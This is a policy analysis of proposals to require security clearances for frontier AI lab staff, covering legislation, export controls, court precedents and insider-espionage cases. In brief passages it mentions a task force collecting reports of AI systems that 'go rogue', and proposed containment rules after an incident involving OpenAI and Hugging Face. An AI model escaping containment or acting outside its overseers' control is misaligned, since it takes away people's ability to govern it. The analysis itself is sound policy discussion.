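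The case for requiring clearances also assumes that the government can judge people better than a company can, even a company with access to government records. Aschenbrenner comes close to saying this when he argues that only the government has the authority to vet employees intensively and threaten them with prison for leaking. He also cites an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably steal AGI weights if that were its top priority, even after a private crash effort to improve security. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10 percent would take something like a government project. The estimate covers guarded buildings, hardware and intelligence support as well as vetting, so it doesn't show how much clearances would add.

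Harris and Harris undercut this premise by calling the ordinary clearance process slow and poorly informed. Aschenbrenner gives another reason to doubt it, since his list of foreign intelligence successes includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Clearing AI researchers would put details of their debts, relatives and foreign contacts into similar files, which a foreign service could use to choose whom to approach.

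Several writers take foreign espionage seriously and accept much of the argument, but recommend weaker measures. *America's Endangered AI* calls for binding minimum controls and for rules that prevent any one person from removing critical weights alone. It would give some company staff clearances "when appropriate," mainly so that they can exchange information with government agencies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommends that companies vet people in proportion to their access, with government help, and keep employing foreign researchers. IFP would have the government help operators of advanced AI data centers screen personnel. These writers differ from Aschenbrenner mainly on how much of the security work the government has to take over.

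Aschenbrenner's case for clearances depends on how hard China is trying to steal AGI research. He thinks private companies could probably withstand ordinary economic espionage if they adopted the practices of secretive hedge funds. He thinks government-level measures become necessary once stealing AGI is a top priority for foreign intelligence services. In 2024, he expected this to happen within a few years, so he wanted preparations to start early. Someone who sees less evidence of such an effort could accept most of his reasoning and still think clearances can wait.

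### Los Alamos as a model for staffing

The usual model for these proposals is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) looks at what the comparison would mean for staff.

Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's secret town in New Mexico, appeared on no public map. Families arrived under code names and lived in government housing, and their children went to school behind fences. Officials monitored communication with the outside world and kept working groups apart. Scientists could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues and had to report contact with anyone outside their usual circles. AI Frontiers reports that the whole project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and that the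 FBI checked the background of every one. The Federation of American Scientists has pointed out that espionage still occurred, although the project's official history claimed in 1944 that it had not.

Vetting was therefore one part of a much larger system, and the rest would be hard to copy. The US government was building the atomic bomb in wartime and had few rivals for the scientists it needed. Today AI engineers can choose among wealthy companies, including Chinese ones. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work for a startup instead. Harris and Harris, who also want remote sites, are more hopeful. They think many of the best researchers regard superintelligence as a calling and would put up with isolation and surveillance to work on it. Neither side offers survey evidence.

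A smaller classified program might be easier to staff. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, told AI Frontiers that even the highest security level would not require a whole company to work in sealed rooms, because most work doesn't require direct access to the full weights. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any given breakthrough. If he is right, a company could limit security like that at Los Alamos to those people. But his own list of measures includes secure rooms for all research personnel, and a company would have to reorganize its research before it could restrict so few people.

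AI companies also have customers, which Los Alamos did not. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a model for anyone to use. Once a model is online, outsiders can learn from it without recruiting an insider. In distillation, for example, they train a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers. Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent such extraction from a system connected to the internet. The Los Alamos approach could protect a model during development, or one that only the government uses, but it would protect a commercial product much less.

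Aschenbrenner's best historical example of useful secrecy predates Los Alamos. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard urged him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. German scientists mismeasured graphite the next year and turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed their program. The story shows that keeping one result secret can matter a great deal, but not that vetting works, because Fermi kept the secret voluntarily.

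In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) thinks the atomic comparison breaks down quickly, but that the Energy Department, which inherited much of the Manhattan Project, still has institutions that could help with AI. They could offer experience in running sensitive laboratories without moving researchers to a secret town.

### Does the framing feed an arms race?

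Some critics object to the race to build AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a US national project would alarm other countries, which could see it as an attempt to build weapons that threaten them. The paper calls such a project very dangerous and unlikely to achieve its goals, and extends the argument to weaker forms of government involvement. Moving AI researchers into classified programs would be a visible sign that the US government expected to build a weapon, and would make it harder for China to see whether the United States was holding back.

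A government might also join a race on bad information. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, so the figures come from people who profit from them. The January 2026 memo she criticizes takes the arms race for granted. An essay on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, similarly argues that in the 1940s the fear that Germany would build a bomb first justified the scientists' work, although that threat had largely faded by then. If most of the people who understood frontier AI held clearances, outsiders would find it even harder to test official claims about China's progress.

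Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun, citing Chinese infrastructure plans worth roughly $250 billion. They also argue that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke rivals just as a government project would. Aschenbrenner adds that security makes caution possible by protecting a country's lead, since a country a year or two ahead could spend six months on safety research, while one only a month or two ahead would have to race.

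These replies work fairly well against the idea that leaving the companies alone would keep things calm. They are a weaker defense of the project Harris and Harris propose, which would include offensive operations to disrupt Chinese AI programs. Harris and Harris accept that these operations risk escalation. A clearance rule like Arnold's would not need them and would probably alarm China less. Even a government that wanted to stop the race might have a use for vetted staff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a national project could switch to developing the technology needed to enforce a halt, and it would then have to trust the people who held the most dangerous models.

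### Could rivals catch up without spies?

Ideas spread when people change jobs, and recruiting a competitor's researcher is usually legal. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. A clearance investigation looks for signs that someone would betray a trust, so it might find nothing wrong with a researcher who later accepts a better offer and takes years of know-how along. This may be why Aschenbrenner pairs vetting with limits on leaving, which would restrict staff much more than a background check.

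Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that secrecy can still work. Leading AI companies have stopped publishing their main advances, and trading firms such as Jane Street keep their edge even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour. The comparison supports strict company security, but trading firms protect their secrets without government clearances. They also face competitors more often than intelligence services, so their success does not show that a company could keep secrets from a determined state.

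The critics' best evidence on rivals comes from the advocates. Harris and Harris call Chinese AI companies "genuine contenders, even absent espionage." They credit three fairly simple techniques with making a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek more than ten times as efficient in its use of computing power. DeepSeek then published the techniques, so American companies could learn from them. Rivals can also use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, and OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek built its R1 model this way. Vetting employees would not have prevented DeepSeek's efficiency gains or any distillation.

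Aschenbrenner replies that the size of the lead matters even if China can compete on its own. He thinks China may be able to build data centers faster than the United States, in which case it could win if stolen methods let it catch up. He also points to Russia, Iran and North Korea, which might be able to get superintelligence only by stealing it. The risk of theft by these three countries is a better argument for protecting finished weights than for keeping every method secret, because a country with few chips or experts gains most from a model that someone else has already trained.

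How much China would gain from stolen methods depends partly on what limits its companies. Harris and Harris report that DeepSeek's chief executive named US export controls on chips as the main limit. A country short of chips has more to gain from methods that use them efficiently, which strengthens the case for guarding those methods. But the shortage also gives Chinese researchers a strong reason to invent such methods themselves, and the more often they succeed, the less a clearance requirement would delay China.

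## What has the US government done, and could it require clearances?

None of the main federal measures on AI security since 2024 requires the staff of frontier AI companies to hold clearances. In 2025 Congress considered two bills that mentioned personnel vetting, then passed a law that left it out. In June 2026 the White House offered to help companies vet their staff. A week later the Commerce Department used export law in a way that kept one company's foreign employees from accessing its newest models. Existing law lets the government require clearances for classified contract work, but it would probably need a new statute to require them for ordinary commercial research.

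### From the 2024 memorandum to the 2025 defense act

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. It directed intelligence agencies to look for foreign spying on US AI companies and to warn developers of what they found. It also made bringing skilled foreign AI workers into the country a national security priority. Biden relied mostly on voluntary cooperation from the companies. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that his approach sent frontier model testing through a civilian standards body and did not make it compulsory. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June 2026.

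Congress took up staff vetting in 2025. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a House bill from June, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting the most dangerous AI systems from theft. Clearances come up only in a passage that would have the NSA describe a "hypothetical initiative" to build such systems in a highly secure government setting, including its "personnel vetting and security clearance adjudication processes." The clearances would go to staff on that government project, which is much like the one Aschenbrenner predicts, and nobody at a private company would need one. The NSA would also work out which levels of security, "if any," require substantial government involvement, but under a separate clause this would not authorize any regulation.

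Senator Todd Young's version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, followed in November. Young removed the hypothetical project and the reference to clearances that came with it, but kept vetting and addressed it to a wider audience. The NSA would publish guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage, including "ways to mitigate insider threats, including personnel vetting processes." The best practices would have to be unclassified, so any company could read them, but companies would not be required to follow them.

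Congress then enacted narrower language on the same subject in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the annual defense act that became law on December 18, 2025. It requires the NSA to write guidance that identifies weak points in advanced AI, the parts of the development process that would help a hostile state, and strategies against cyber threats. Unlike Young's bill, the final text does not mention vetting, insider threats or counterintelligence.

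| | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the NSA would write | A playbook, partly about a hypothetical government project | Guidance on theft and sabotage | Guidance on theft and sabotage by hostile states |
| Staff | Vetting and clearance decisions within that project | Insider threats, including vetting | No mention |
| Final report to Congress | 270 days after enactment | 365 days after enactment | None required |
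| Status | Proposed | Proposed | Enacted |

The NSA can still cover staff in its guidance, because the list of required topics does not rule out others and an employee is an obvious way into the development process. But Congress did not require it to, and the NSA's work with companies on the guidance is voluntary under the law.

According to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), section 1513 of the same defense act requires the Secretary of War to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI that covers insider threats, among other risks. The standards must be proportionate to the risk. If the Pentagon writes them into its contracts, AI companies that sell to it might have to vet some staff, though the framework could instead rely on monitoring and access limits to address insider threats.

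### The offer to "willing" companies

The White House returned to staff vetting on June 5, 2026, in the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, but Section 4(c) is about protecting the technology. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, testing defenses together, "assisting with personnel vetting," joint security research, and help protecting data centers.

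The officials had to pursue partnerships, but they could leave vetting out of them, and no company had to join. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the partnerships as an offer, and the law firm Crowell & Moring also interprets the effort as voluntary in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. Section 4(c) therefore provides for government help with company vetting but does not require clearances.

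The memorandum does not define "assisting." Mitch and colleagues had set out a range of possibilities the year before:

- DCSA, the Pentagon's investigating agency, could run full clearance investigations on company staff whose work the government considers important to the nation, even without a federal contract. Those who passed would get a clearance and go into continuous vetting. Only US citizens could take part.
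- DCSA could run selected checks, for example for links to foreign intelligence services, and give the findings to the company, which would decide what to do. This could cover foreign staff, but it would need new legal authority and new procedures.
- Companies could submit names for screening against security databases and get back a simple pass or fail.

NSPM-11 can't give agencies the missing authority, because they must carry it out within existing law. They could probably start offering advice now on how to run a vetting program, or briefings on how foreign intelligence services recruit engineers. But according to Mitch and colleagues, much of the work of investigating people who have no government role would need more than a presidential memorandum.

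State law is another reason companies might want help. Most frontier companies have their headquarters in California. When an employer there pays an outside firm for an investigative report on a candidate, it must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because following them could mean giving a suspected agent the counterintelligence file. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, and that Congress could override the state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

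This would solve the company's problem but could leave employees with less recourse than contractors have. Contractors who lose a clearance can ask for a hearing. Someone who loses access because of a confidential recommendation might not get one, and might not learn that the government was involved. An assistance program could include an appeal, but neither section 4(c) nor the Just Security proposal describes one.

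### The June export controls

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a "deemed export." Chipmakers and defense contractors have worked with this rule for decades, but it had mattered less to AI companies because the government had not generally required licenses for access to their models.

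On June 12, 2026, a week after NSPM-11, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a license to export or transfer two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Just Security, the requirement applied to every country and every foreign person, including foreign persons in the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also stopped its own foreign employees from using them.

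The two sides negotiated for about two weeks. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access. The settlement covered only those two models, so the department could send a similar letter about a future model from any company.

For Anthropic's staff, the letter worked as a nationality bar. It excluded foreign researchers and exempted US citizens without considering anyone's record, debts, grievances or foreign contacts. The controls were also very broad for a measure that might protect secrets, since they covered everyone who used the models as well as the few people who could copy the weights.

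Before the June 12 letter, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at US labs from access to frontier models, according to the technology news outlet The Information. Industry objected, and the idea stayed out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2. Just Security had this account secondhand. The letter briefly had much the same effect as such a ban at one company, but the account does not show that the officials who wrote it were trying to revive the idea.

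The executive order had taken a milder approach. According to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, it asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It says expressly that it does not create a mandatory licensing or preclearance system for new models. Lawfare attributes this disclaimer to a fight over "whether voluntary stays voluntary."

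Critics thought the export controls settled that dispute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written while the controls were in force, called the order an involuntary licensing system in practice. It added that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly called the framework "voluntary" in name only. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the administration had still not published the framework, leaving it unclear which models it covers.

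These events affect how literally to read the word "willing" in NSPM-11. A company that fears another letter might accept government vetting of its staff to stay on good terms with Washington. So far, though, the evidence of pressure concerns model releases, and a company could cooperate fully on testing without giving the government a say in hiring.

### After the October deadline

The 120 days ran out on October 3, 2026. The next day President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Trump said it would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumer and public interest groups, and religious organizations. By October 16 the task force had started work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies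 to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The reports are to cover AI systems that go rogue, not whether employees can be trusted.

Clayton is also one of the officials responsible for the partnerships in section 4(c), so the task force could take up vetting later. Agencies may already be helping some companies without announcing it. Section 4(c) does not require them to announce a partnership, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they screen their staff. Outside experts seem not to have been satisfied, since Feldman and colleagues published their appeal to the president on November 30, eight weeks after the deadline.

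The bills that drew attention in late 2026 mostly concerned AI systems and contractors' reporting. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, a major House AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment rules limit what a model can reach, and they would apply to a lab whether or not its staff held clearances. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The voluntary guidance could include advice on vetting, but it could not make clearances a condition of employment.

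The annual defense bill is the most likely place for firmer language, because Congress used the previous one to pass section 6601. Nguyen, a former NSA official, urged lawmakers to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into the next defense and intelligence bills. He listed rules on autonomous weapons, a ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, checks on the reliability of AI systems, and money for talent and computing, but he did not list help with personnel vetting.

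### Clearances that companies want

AI companies have themselves asked for clearances. In its March 2025 recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan, Anthropic called for "expedited security clearances for industry professionals" and classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies. The aim was to let company staff receive classified warnings about who was trying to break in and how.

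A clearance of this kind lets a company receive classified briefings it could not otherwise get. Only a few security staff and executives hold one, and engineers who don't want to be investigated can keep working as before. If the government denies an application, the company can send someone else to the briefing, whereas under a clearance requirement a researcher who was denied would lose their job. Companies' requests for clearances are therefore poor evidence that they would accept a requirement.

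The narrower arrangement has a precedent. The Department of Homeland Security has sponsored clearances for selected people at critical infrastructure companies so that they can receive threat briefings. Unlike ordinary contractor clearances, these do not depend on a classified contract.

Clearances are awkward even for sharing intelligence. Mitch and colleagues point out that cleared staff need secure rooms to read the material in and cannot freely pass it on to the colleagues who have to fix the problem. Google already handles classified data, but newer companies may lack the facilities. Agencies can instead write a "tearline," a version of a report that leaves out the secret sources and keeps the useful warning. For example, an intelligence agency that spots a phishing campaign against AI companies could send each company's security team the signs to look for. Team members would not need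 clearances and could report back on what they found.

### Using contracts and export licenses

The government could most easily require clearances through contracts, because staff who handle classified work already need them. It could widen the requirement by putting more of a company's work under classified contracts, or by paying for a special version of a model whose weights are classified from the start. The usual rules for classified contracts would cover this work because the government would be the customer.

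Extending this to the company's commercial research is harder because most of the engineers doing that research don't need access to classified information. The government could still require some other background check in the contract. It already investigates many contractor employees who have no access to classified information, including the scientists in one of the Supreme Court cases below.

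A company can also turn the contract down. Mitch and colleagues expect that very strict conditions on federal sales would deter some developers, and the conditions would not affect a developer that sold nothing to the government. The government has shown that it will use its leverage. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, such as the requirement that no supplier be able to disable a system the military relies on. Waivers can last at most a year. Staff vetting is not one of those policies, so refusing to help with vetting would not by itself count as a violation.

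According to Nguyen, Anthropic refused to drop terms in its Pentagon contract that kept its model out of lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. If the contract had also required clearances, that requirement would have ended with the contract.

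Export licensing can apply to companies that have no federal contracts, but it covers only their foreign staff. The Commerce Department could require licenses for access to a certain kind of model, then grant them on condition that the company vet each person. The existing process is a little like vetting. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a resume. Officials review it for the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere, and they can attach security conditions to an approval. The company must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide.

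The effect on staff would depend heavily on their nationality. Exceptions in the export rules let companies share some technology with people from partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse all licenses for Chinese nationals. These rules may affect some staff even when the model itself is uncontrolled, because its answers can contain controlled information. Just Security gives the example of an employee who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of chemical or nuclear weapons.

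Export law does not limit which US citizens and permanent residents can work on a model inside the country, so it is a poor substitute for clearances, which are meant to find risky people among citizens too.

Formal rules would also protect companies from some lawsuits. Federal immigration law generally forbids employers from rejecting citizens, permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship status. A company that adopted a citizens-only policy on its own could break the law by turning away a permanent resident. The law makes an exception only for discrimination required by a law, regulation, executive order or government contract, so a clearance requirement with a proper legal basis could qualify.

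### Classifying commercial research

If the government adopted Arnold's proposal to treat high-risk models as state secrets, staff working on those models would almost automatically need clearances. The current executive order on classification generally does not cover a company's own model. The president could rewrite the order, but its legal basis is the power to protect the government's own secrets. If officials classified a model that a company had trained with its own money, the company would have strong grounds to sue and might demand compensation for lost business.

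Congress has twice gone further. One of the two laws, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret even if no public money went into the invention. The inventor can seek compensation. The act would do little here because it applies to people who file for patents, and an AI company can keep its training methods as trade secrets instead.

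The Atomic Energy Act is the better model. Congress passed it in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954 to let private companies build reactors. The act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of the materials for them, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever discovers it, unless the government releases it. Under the act, a licensed private company must keep its employees away from Restricted Data until the government has investigated them and decided that their access would not endanger national security.

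An AI version of the act would also have to define what is secret and require vetting for access to it. The 2025 bills offer a possible starting point for the definition. They cover AI whose theft would pose "a grave national security threat," such as systems that match human experts in cyberattacks, weapons science, persuasion or self-improvement, and they let the head of the NSA decide which systems qualify. That definition may be adequate for deciding what a playbook should discuss, but it would be a very uncertain trigger for secrecy, because a company could begin training an ordinary commercial product and find at the end that its staff needed clearances to look at it.

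Nuclear secrets are also easier to separate from civilian uses and research than AI secrets are. A power company can sell electricity without telling customers how to enrich uranium, but a company that sells access to a model also exposes it to distillation, in which others train their own models on its outputs. Congress could protect only the weights and unpublished training methods and still let customers use the finished model. It would still have to decide how to treat university researchers who developed the same methods independently, because a strict born-secret rule would make their knowledge a state secret.

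The courts have never fully settled whether the government can constitutionally treat information as "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to block *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A law that declared AI research born secret would raise the same First Amendment question for a much larger field, whose researchers are used to publishing.

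Congress could avoid that question by regulating the job instead of the information. It already requires background checks for unescorted access to secure areas of ports, even though those workers handle no secrets. A law could likewise bar anyone from having custody of certain model weights without passing a federal investigation. Passing would license them to do the job without giving them a right to see classified information, but to the employee the requirement would feel much like a clearance.

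### What the Supreme Court has allowed

Three Supreme Court cases bear on how far such a law could go. *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), which led to hearings for contractors, concerned William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and general manager of a private company that did work for the Navy. The government revoked his clearance over alleged Communist associations, relying partly on informants he could not question. His employer let him go, and he could not find other work in his field. The Court ruled only that neither the president nor Congress had clearly authorized such a process. It did not decide whether the Constitution would permit the process if either had.

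Under *Greene*, an agency should not rely on vague powers to require clearances for AI staff. A statute or an explicit presidential order would have to set out the procedure, and a procedure that included a hearing would be much safer legally. *Greene* applies less clearly where the company makes the final decision, as it would under NSPM-11. An employee would then have to show that the government was responsible for the loss of the job.

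*United States v. Robel* (1967) concerned a Communist Party member who worked as a machinist at a Seattle shipyard. A 1950 law made it a crime for members of certain Communist organizations to work at any defense facility. The Court struck down the ban for violating the freedom of association because it made no exception for passive members, for members who did not share the party's unlawful aims, or for jobs with no bearing on security. The Court added that Congress could still use a narrower law to keep likely saboteurs out of sensitive positions.

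Under *Robel*, a law that covered every employee of a frontier AI company would be more likely to be struck down than one that covered only the people who can copy weights or change training code. A law that excluded all members of a particular movement would be even more likely to be struck down, even if some members were dangerous. Investigators would have to look at what each person had done or was likely to do.

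*NASA v. Nelson* (2011) is the Supreme Court case most favorable to vetting. Twenty-eight scientists and engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected to new background checks. They worked for the California Institute of Technology, which runs the lab under contract, in jobs that the government classed as low risk. The forms asked the employees about treatment for recent drug use and asked former employers and landlords open-ended questions about the employees' honesty and behavior. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information. It then upheld the questions as reasonable, partly because a federal privacy law limited what the government could do with the answers.

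The questions in a clearance investigation go further than those in *Nelson*, but the jobs are also more sensitive, so *Nelson* suggests that a challenge to the questions alone would probably fail. However, the Court relied on the fact that NASA was managing its own operations at a laboratory it owned. At an AI company with no federal contract, the government would be regulating someone else's workplace. Judges rarely second-guess the denial of an individual clearance, so AI staff would do better to challenge the law or its procedures in court than the decision in their own case.

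## How well do clearances stop insiders?

Nobody has measured how many insiders clearances stop. The evidence comes from a few cases at AI companies, where one can ask what a background investigation would have found beforehand, and from a much longer record of cleared government staff who spied or leaked.

### What would investigators have found at the AI companies?

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It was hidden in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors say office cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not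 authorized to attend meetings there. He pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. His trial is due to begin in January 2027.

Prosecutors have suggested wrongdoing beyond what they have charged. In a detention memo described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), they wrote that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. They allege that this person wanted him to join a Saudi AI initiative, and that he answered that he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested. They also allege that a Saudi military official booked a flight out of the country for Alfozan's family after the arrest. Alfozan's lawyer says the official is a relative by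 marriage.

AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan has not been charged with spying. The judge who released him on a $1 million bond in November said that "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say they are still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC. OpenAI has seen no sign that he took model weights, source code or customer data.

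A formal clearance requirement would almost certainly have excluded Alfozan without an investigation, because he is not a US citizen. If investigators had looked at him anyway when OpenAI hired him in July 2025, they would have found an engineer whose LinkedIn profile listed an earlier job at Meta (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*). The clearance questionnaire asks about close contacts abroad, so if the royal contact was close enough to count, he would have had to disclose or conceal it. Routine record checks do not cover private WhatsApp messages. Even full disclosure would have shown only that someone in his home country wanted to hire him, which is true of many good engineers. He also worked on a product team, so a requirement limited to people who can copy weights or alter training might not have covered him.

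A jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, although the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

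Ding joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors date the first thefts to three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him. A check at hiring would have found nothing except his Chinese nationality, which would have ruled out a clearance by itself. According to the indictment, he spent about five months in China from October 2022, raising money for the company courting him, and then founded his own AI company there. Continuous vetting might have flagged the travel, and cleared staff have to report such trips and outside work. Google could have required the same reports without involving the government. It discovered Ding's own company only after he had presented it to investors in Beijing.

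Xuechen Li's case is mostly allegation. Li joined Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2024, after a Stanford doctorate, as one of its first engineers (Keegan, *Musk's xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets*). xAI says that he copied its files on July 25, 2025, the day he finished selling about $7 million of its shares, and then resigned to join OpenAI. It also says that he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). A court temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer (Beck Reed Riden, *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*). The FBI was investigating him as of February 2026. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that case for good in June because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI encouraged any theft (Bloomberg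 Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

If xAI's account is right, a clearance investigation would probably have missed Li. Investigators look for debts and unexplained wealth, and Li's money came from his employer. The alleged beneficiary was an American competitor, not a foreign state. Nothing public suggests he planned any of this when xAI hired him.

Clearance investigations seem to work much better against applicants who use false identities, such as those Anthropic has told investors about. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a remote software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which found no problems because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. The company noticed only when his new laptop began loading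 malware. An impostor would have much more trouble passing the fingerprint check and interviews in a clearance investigation.

An accomplice with a real identity is harder to catch. Minh Phuong Vong, a US citizen in Maryland, admitted in 2025 that he had let a developer in China do remote programming jobs in his name. One job was on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which had approved Vong for a government access card. The government had checked Vong, not the developer who was doing the work. Requiring people to work on site would have prevented this more reliably than a longer investigation.

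### Cleared people who spied or leaked

All five people in the table below held Top Secret clearances when they betrayed their employers.

| Person | Job | When it began | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer | 1985, about two decades after he joined | A search for a mole that examined his finances, ending in his arrest in 1994 |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI agent | 1979, three years after he joined | The FBI bought a file from a Russian source and arrested him in 2001 |
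| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency analyst | Before she joined in 1985 | An FBI search for a Cuban agent, ending in her arrest in 2001 |
| Edward Snowden | Contractor for the National Security Agency | About 2012, some six years after the CIA first hired him | He identified himself in 2013 |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard technician | 2022, within about a year of getting his clearance | His posts spread beyond a private chat group, and the FBI arrested him in 2023 |

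Of the five, only Montes was already working for a foreign service when her agency hired her. Cuban intelligence had recruited her while she was a graduate student with a clerical job at the Justice Department. She objected to US policy in Central America and took almost no money, so a search for debts would not have exposed her. In 1994 she passed a polygraph test. The other four turned after they were hired, so the investigators who first cleared them may have judged them correctly.

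The Ames case is the most embarrassing one for the clearance system because he showed the kind of signs that vetting is supposed to catch. He started selling secrets when he was short of money. Then, while on a government salary, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and banks had reported some of his large cash transactions to the Treasury. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. The FBI never required Hanssen to take a polygraph in his 25 years there.

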